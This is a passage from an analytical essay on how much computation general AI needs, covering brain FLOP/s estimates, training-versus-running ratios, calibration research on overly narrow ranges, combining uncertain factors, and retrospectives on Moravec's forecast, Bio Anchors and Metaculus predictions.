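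The estimate for the brain is the least certain part of the comparison. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is 5 to 50,000 times the computing speed Mistral Large 4 needs to produce 20 tokens a second. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain and says any such figure is uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction. Sharma uses the figure only for comparison and does not claim that a machine that fast would reproduce a mind.

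Tokens per second is also a somewhat arbitrary measure, because a company can choose how fast to run a model. Amazon says Ergo writes over 400 tokens a second on its standard chips and 2,200 on a special system. At those speeds it does about 4 × 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ergo does about a hundred times as much computation per second at 2,200 tokens a second as it would at 20, but it only finishes tasks sooner and is no better at any of them.

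Even at 2,200 tokens a second, a model that can do substantial programming jobs uses less computation than the middle estimate for the brain. Anyone who thinks a machine needs far more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to be generally intelligent has to explain which abilities these models lack and why those should take so much more computation than the ones they have.

### Training compared with running

People and models differ much more in how they divide computation between learning and working. Byrnes estimated that people use about 20 times as much computation for learning as for a year of work. Karnofsky put the same ratio at several hundred million for AI.

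DeepSeek-V3, a real model released in December 2024, falls between the two. It has 37 billion active parameters, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it, because the computer also has to work out how each parameter should change. Training therefore took six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Writing 20 tokens a second without a break for a year takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so training took about 70,000 times as much computation as a year of running.

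| | Learning | Running for a year | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 6 × 10²³ FLOP over 20 years | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3, at 20 tokens a second | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 70,000 |

The model's ratio is 3,500 times the person's, mostly because running the model takes so little computation. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about five times as much computation as a brain performs in its first 20 years, while running it takes nearly 700 times less than running the brain. If the brain does only 10¹³ FLOP/s, most of the difference comes from training instead. Training the model then takes 500 times as much computation as a childhood, and running it takes about a seventh as much as running the brain. The person's ratio is 20 either way, because the same brain does the learning and the working at the same speed.

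The model's ratio depends on how fast the model runs. At 400 tokens a second, the ratio would fall to 3,500. It also leaves out the computation used for failed experiments and earlier models. The figure for people leaves out evolution, which prepared the brain to learn from much less text. Cannell estimates that a person learns language from at most about 3 billion tokens, a hundredth of the text used to train GPT-3. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 5,000 times as much text as that person.

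A high ratio is less wasteful than it looks, because a developer can train a model once and then run any number of copies, whereas every human engineer has to grow up separately. If a million copies of DeepSeek-V3 each ran for a year at 20 tokens a second, training would make up only about 7% of the total computation.

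## How wide the uncertainty should be

Carlsmith's range for the brain covers a factor of 10,000, and Byrnes and the Metaculus crowd differ by a factor of about 3,000 on how much computing speed a working system will need. Anyone using these figures has to decide how wide a range to put around them. A range wide enough to always be right is uninformative, but people far more often make their ranges too narrow.

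### How often people's ranges miss

Calibrated intervals contain the truth as often as their author says they will. If somebody gives a hundred 90% intervals, about ninety of them should contain the right answer. A single miss shows little about calibration, so psychologists test people on many questions with known answers.

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa described the best-known test in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, first drafted in 1969. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) review it and about a dozen similar studies in *Calibration of Probabilities*. The participants were students on Harvard courses who knew the basics of decision analysis. For each unknown quantity, they gave a best guess, a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the truth, and a much wider range.

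Only about a third of the true values fell inside the 50% ranges. The wider ranges fell further short of their stated confidence. One group had to leave a 1% chance on each side, so 2% of the true values should have fallen outside, but 46% did. A second group had to leave a 0.1% chance on each side, and 40% fell outside instead of 0.2%. A third group gave the lowest and highest possible values, and 47% fell outside. A fourth gave values that would be "astonishingly" low and high, and 38% fell outside. The students seem to have given much the same range whatever level of confidence they were asked for.

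Alpert and Raiffa then showed other groups their results on ten questions, urged them to set their extreme values further apart, and gave them ten more questions. In two of these groups, misses fell from 39% to 23%, still more than ten times as many as there should have been.

People can still set their ranges too narrow when they have relevant data. In a 1973 study, 31 people predicted 14 quantities with historical figures in front of them. For example, they predicted the consumer price index for December 1970 from its quarterly figures for March 1962 to June 1970. Their 98% ranges missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if they had used the lowest and highest historical figures as their range.

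The way an experimenter asks the question can matter more. Another study compared people who gave ranges with people who gave the probability that a quantity exceeded a stated value, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million inhabitants. The ranges people gave missed the true value 34% of the time, while ranges the experimenters worked out from the probabilities missed only 5% of the time. This is a reason to prefer statements like Carlsmith's, that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, to a range alone.

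Weather forecasters did best. In two experiments, they gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time, and they missed 27% and 21% of the time. Forecasters in another study did badly. Lichtenstein and colleagues think the good results may come from years of daily practice with probabilities. People who estimate how much computation general intelligence needs have never been able to check their estimates against a known answer.

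Most of these studies asked about quantities such as the percentage of students who prefer bourbon to Scotch, which nobody can get wrong by a factor of a million. The populations of countries are a closer comparison because they range from about a thousand to over a billion. When 19 people gave ranges that should have contained a third of these populations, only 16% fell inside. In a later experiment, the ranges contained 23% of populations, 27% of the heights of well-known buildings and 47% of the ages of famous people. The participants presumably knew least about the populations and most about the ages, so their ranges contained fewer of the true values when they knew less about the subject.

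Somebody who knows that ranges tend to be too narrow may already have widened theirs, so widening every range could overcorrect. To avoid this, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) that people first write down whatever range seems reasonable, without trying to correct it, and then stretch it by a factor of about 1.5. If errors follow a normal curve, this turns a range that contains the truth a third of the time into one that contains it roughly half the time. For quantities that can't be negative, he stretches the range on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios.

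Gelman's factor applies to 50% ranges. By the same reasoning, a 98% range that misses the true value 39% of the time needs to be about 2.7 times as wide. Ranges meant to cover 98% of cases need more widening than 50% ranges because very large errors are more common than a normal curve predicts. The psychologist Jon Baron, whom Gelman consulted, doubted that any mathematical correction would work consistently, since the cause is psychological.

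### Combining uncertain factors

Carlsmith's main estimate multiplies three uncertain numbers: the synapses in the brain (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵), the spikes each synapse receives per second (0.1 to 1), and the FLOP needed for each spike (1 to 100). The first two ranges each cover one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), and the third covers two.

Carlsmith's overall range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s comes from multiplying the three low ends together and the three high ends together, so it spans 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 orders of magnitude. However, three independent numbers are unlikely all to be very high at once. If each range is a 90% interval, with a 5% chance that the number is above it, the chance that all three numbers are above their ranges is only 1 in 8,000.

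When errors are independent and roughly normal on the logarithmic scale, the width of the combined range is the square root of the sum of the squared widths. Here that is √(1² + 1² + 2²) = √6, or about 2.4 orders of magnitude. The middle of the product's range is 10¹⁴·⁵ × 10⁻⁰·⁵ × 10¹ = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the 90% interval runs from about 6 × 10¹³ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

The widest factor accounts for most of the uncertainty in the result. Exact counts of synapses and spikes would reduce the total width only from 2.4 to 2, while knowing exactly how much arithmetic each spike needs would reduce it to 1.4.

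This interval describes the computation needed to do what the brain does in roughly the same way. To estimate what general intelligence needs, we also have to allow for a more efficient program. Byrnes suggests, without claiming to justify it, that running the brain's methods directly might take about a hundredth of the computation that simulating neurons would. Suppose this fourth factor could be anything from 1, meaning no saving, down to 1/1,000. It then covers three orders of magnitude, with its middle at about 1/30.

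Adding the guess about software as a fourth factor moves the centre down to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and increases the width to the square root of 6 + 9, or about 3.9. This guess has a wider range than any of the biological factors. The chance that the RTX 4090's 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would be enough is about 7% with three factors and about 64% with four.

The errors in the ranges might also be correlated. Someone who thinks neurons are simple will tend to choose low values for the FLOP per spike and expect large savings from a better program. If so, the errors cancel less, and the interval should be closer to the stacked one.

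### When the calculation itself is wrong

The interval assumes that the formula multiplies the right quantities. The formula leaves out anything the brain does without spikes, for example, and assumes that a synapse needs no computation while it is silent. If either choice is badly wrong, the answer could be far outside even a carefully estimated interval.

Carlsmith's own probabilities allow for such mistakes. The three-factor interval implies a chance of less than one in a trillion that the requirement exceeds 10²¹ FLOP/s, whereas he says only that the chance is below 10%. Even if he put it at 1%, he would be allowing for errors that his three factors don't cover.

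As a rough calculation, suppose there is an 80% chance that the four-factor calculation is basically sound. If it isn't, suppose the requirement is equally likely to be any order of magnitude from 10⁸ FLOP/s, the speed of a 1995 home computer, to 10²⁰, the highest estimate based on artificial copies of the retina. The 90% interval then grows from 3.9 to about 6.4 orders of magnitude.

| Calculation | Centre, FLOP/s | Width, orders of magnitude | Interval, FLOP/s |
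| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three factors, extremes stacked | 10¹⁵ | 4 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Three factors, independent | 10¹⁵ | 2.4 | 6 × 10¹³ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Four factors, independent | 3 × 10¹³ | 3.9 | 4 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Four factors, with a 20% chance that the method is wrong | 3 × 10¹³ | 6.4 | 4 × 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁷ |

The 20% is only an illustration, but the evidence on people's ranges also suggests a wider interval. Stretching the four-factor interval by a factor of 1.5 makes it 5.8 orders of magnitude wide, and stretching it by 2.7 makes it more than 10. Carlsmith may have set his ranges more carefully than Harvard students did in 1969, but he also relied on judgement to choose where they ended.

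Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a similar problem in a 1970s study of nuclear power safety. The study gave each failure rate a 90% range on a logarithmic scale and combined the ranges at several levels of the analysis. If experts' ranges are consistently too narrow, the errors don't cancel when the ranges are combined, so the final range is also too narrow.

### Moravec's forecast

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing speed to predict dates, and we can now partly check two of these forecasts. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec combined his estimate of 10¹³ operations a second with the trend in computing power. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

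Moravec predicted hardware well. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) gives 2008 as the year his predicted supercomputer arrived, though some much more expensive machines had passed 10¹³ FLOP/s several years earlier. The RTX 4090, released in 2022 at about $1,600, is eight times as fast as the personal computer he predicted. By contrast, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to do 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2023, about 240 times the speed of that card.

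Moravec's forecast for when machines would think as well as people is less clear. Yudkowsky's essay is a series of imaginary conversations, and in the first, a fictional Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. Christiano replied that this was uncharitable and probably a misreading. He thought the book suggested something between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Another commenter pointed to a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. A third noted that Moravec later treated cheap hardware as a condition for starting the research, so the programs would take further time. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec may have revised his view after another ten years.

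If Moravec meant 2010, he was wrong about the date, but that doesn't show he was wrong about how much computing speed is needed. His figure of 10¹³ could be more than enough for a program that nobody had written by then. If he meant 2028, his forecast may still be about right.

### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote a much more elaborate forecast, usually called Bio Anchors. Bio Anchors estimated when developers would be able to afford to train a mind, whereas Moravec had estimated when computers would be fast enough to run one. Cotra used the brain's computing speed as only one of her inputs, and her median date was about 2050.

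Since nobody knew how much training would be needed, she took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The highest was the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals in evolutionary history, nearly all of it by nematode worms. Scott Alexander (2026), in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts this at 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

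Between these were anchors for training a neural network about the size of the brain. They differed in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. Yudkowsky quotes the main figures as 10¹⁶ operations a second and 10¹³ training updates. If each update takes one second of activity, training takes about 10²⁹ FLOP. If each takes a year, because the network has to learn to carry out long plans, training takes about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Another anchor assumed a network with only about as much adjustable information as the human genome contains.

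The raw anchors cover about 21 orders of magnitude, but Alexander found that this range has surprisingly little effect on the forecast because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. The forecast hardly changes if he keeps only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to days. He can't tell whether Cotra's method worked as intended or she was lucky.

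The largest error was in how fast methods would improve. Cotra assumed that better methods would reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Epoch AI later measured a factor of about 3 a year. Her main source was the OpenAI analysis that Ngo had mentioned to Yudkowsky, which found a 44-fold improvement in image recognition, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. She chose a lower figure because researchers can improve a narrow, well-defined test more easily than general ability. She also said that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

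Alexander uses a 2025 assessment by John Crox to compare the growth in effective computation assumed in Cotra's model and in a successor to it with the growth Epoch AI measured. Effective computation is the amount of computation available multiplied by the gain from better methods.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
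| Gain from better methods | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective computation | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Effective computation over five years | about 600-fold | about 140,000-fold |

After five years, the actual figure is about 230 times the forecast. Better methods account for a factor of about 65, and extra computation accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.5. Part of the extra computation came from longer training runs, which the forecasts had ignored.

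According to Alexander, developers in 2020 were about twelve orders of magnitude short of Cotra's average requirement. Closing a gap that size takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into the successor model, its date moved to 2030. The corrected model is still unproven because nobody has yet trained the system it describes. Alexander supports the 2030 date mainly by pointing out that it matches what people in the field now expect.

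Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. In about 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised the model as overconfident because it used single fixed values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the time for computing prices to halve, instead of ranges that could change over time. Without a range for the number that mattered most, the model could be too certain even with 21 orders of magnitude between its anchors.

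The three-factor estimate of the brain has the same weakness when used to estimate what AI needs. Leaving out the efficiency of the program is the same as assuming that the saving is exactly 1, with no uncertainty.

### Whether the brain's consumption is relevant

Yudkowsky thinks these forecasts would be flawed even if their numbers were right. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but we can't use that figure to work out how much power a thinking machine will need or when one will arrive, because we know brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that a brain and an AI will use computation just as differently, and that we accept comparing their computation only because we don't understand either well enough to see the difference.

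He says the arrival of general AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. We can plot only the first of these. The computing power needed falls as knowledge grows, but we can't tell from the brain how fast.

This also means that estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. Around 2006, someone estimated that evolution had needed about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human mind. Yudkowsky says he dismissed this figure as far too high for AI. He didn't know which better method people would find, but he reasoned that they would repeat evolution only if they had no idea how to design a mind, and he was sure they would learn something about it.

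In the essay, the imaginary staff of Open Philanthropy raise a good objection. If their method would work, the computing it requires is an upper limit, and it makes sense to say the true figure is lower. If it might not work at all, their figure could be too high or too low. Yudkowsky admits this has some force. He settles on two separate claims: that the biological estimate is very weak evidence about dates, and that their dates look too late given his own view of AI.

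In the comments, Carl Shulman, another researcher who has studied AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on hardware. The computation available to AI researchers has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. He therefore expects hardware to explain more of the progress, especially because researchers discovered many better methods through experiments that needed the new hardware. He also thinks evolution's total computation makes extremely high requirements unlikely, and he gives a low probability to general intelligence in something smaller than an insect's brain.

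The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that hardware could be so important. She asked whether a chess-style search could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra computing power, or whether an early chatbot could match GPT-3. Another AI researcher, Mark Xu, suggested that every method improves with more computing power up to some point, then levels off. New methods matter mainly because they level off later. They might save little computation at the scale previously available but still be essential for making use of more.

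Christiano gave his chess figures as evidence for Shulman's side, since cheaper hardware had saved far more than better programs at the 1995 level of play. Xu's account would explain why better programs saved more at the 2015 level, which the old programs couldn't reach on any affordable hardware.

Events since 2021 have matched the forecasters' expectations somewhat better than Yudkowsky's. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Alexander points out that no change of method so far has been large enough to make Cotra's measurements meaningless. Yudkowsky did say that the date could be early, either because existing methods worked sooner than Cotra expected or because somebody found better ones. Alexander thinks the first is happening.

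Yudkowsky also gave mixture of experts as an example of a method that would upset Cotra's calculation if it worked, though he didn't expect it to succeed. Most of the largest open models now use it. He was wrong about that method, but he correctly predicted that methods needing less computation would appear.

The 20-watt argument is a good reason not to centre an estimate for a very different design on the brain's estimated computing speed, but it is a weaker reason to ignore that speed altogether. Mistral Large 4 was designed without any attempt to match the brain's speed, and at 20 tokens a second it uses about 1/500 of the computation in Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. That difference is large, but small compared with the 11 orders of magnitude between the 286 and the Metaculus forecast.

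### Why more uncertainty need not mean a later date

People sometimes argue, as a character called Humbali does in Yudkowsky's essay, that anyone who expects AI soon should move their date later in case they are wrong. Someone who expects AI within 20 years concentrates their probability in fewer years than someone who expects it within 50, so Humbali thinks a less confident person should spread their probability over more years, which makes their median later.

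Yudkowsky answers that this reasoning would also justify a median of 50,000 years from now. That forecast spreads its probability over far more years, but it implies about a 99% chance that nobody will build general AI in the next thousand years. Most people would call that extremely overconfident. Doubt about an estimate is a reason to widen it, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

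The same is true of the computing speed required. Doubling the width of the three-factor estimate, which is centred on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, raises the chance that one RTX 4090 is fast enough from about 7% to 23%. It also raises the chance that the requirement is above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from less than 1% to about 9%. A government worried about gaming PCs would then have more reason to act, although the middle estimate hasn't changed.

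A wide range of computation can also correspond to a fairly narrow range of dates. If effective computation keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, an error of one order of magnitude moves the estimated date by about a year, and an interval of 6.4 orders of magnitude covers about six years. At 3.6-fold a year, the same interval covers more than 11 years. These estimates hold only if growth continues and programs keep up with the hardware, and neither is certain.

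### The spread of published guesses

The Metaculus forecast shows how uncertain a group of interested people are. The question is now titled *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* (2019). Its median was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in early 2023, from 108 forecasters, and 1.6 × 10¹⁷ in the latest figures, from 126 forecasters in September 2025. The median fell by only about half, even though language models improved greatly over that period.

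The middle half of the forecast runs from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.4 × 10¹⁹, or about five orders of magnitude. The forecasters give a 7% chance to less than 10¹² and a 4% chance to more than 10²⁶. The remaining 89% covers 14 orders of magnitude, a range more than twice as wide as the widest interval calculated above.

Part of this width comes from the question itself, because Aguirre allows either a brain emulation or a program that passes a test to settle it. A forecaster who expects emulation to come first might reasonably answer 10²² FLOP/s, and one who expects a language model to pass the test first might answer 10¹³, even if they agree completely about how much computing speed each would need. The question also stays open until 2075, so most of the forecasters won't learn soon how accurate they were.

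The 286 does at most about 2 × 10⁶ additions a second, so Yudkowsky's guess about it is about 11 orders of magnitude below the Metaculus median. Not all of that gap is uncertainty about a single number, because the published figures estimate different things. Here are some of them, with what each one estimates.

| Source | Operations per second | What the figure describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky, on the 286 | 2 × 10⁶ | the best program a superintelligence could write |
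| Yudkowsky, on a 1995 home computer | 10⁸ | the best program people could write, perhaps after centuries |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | what the brain does, judged from the retina |
| Byrnes | at most 10¹⁴ | a system some years after people learn how to build it |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | probably enough to match the brain, given the right program |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | what the brain does, judged from its connections |
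| Metaculus, 2025 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | any of three achievements, five years after the first success |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ | emulating a brain, from single neurons down to their chemistry |

Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of what the brain does differ by a factor of 2,000. Byrnes and the Metaculus forecasters both describe systems that people have had a few years to improve, and their estimates differ by a factor of at least 1,600. These are real disagreements of more than three orders of magnitude, but most of the total spread of 11 comes from comparing the best possible program with one that people will soon write.

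The spread of guesses can be a poor measure of uncertainty even when they are all about the same thing. A few people with unusual views can make the spread very wide without making anyone else less sure. Guesses can also agree because they share a mistake. Bostrom's 1998 estimate and Kurzweil's 1999 estimate differ only by a factor of five, but both assumed far too high a firing rate.
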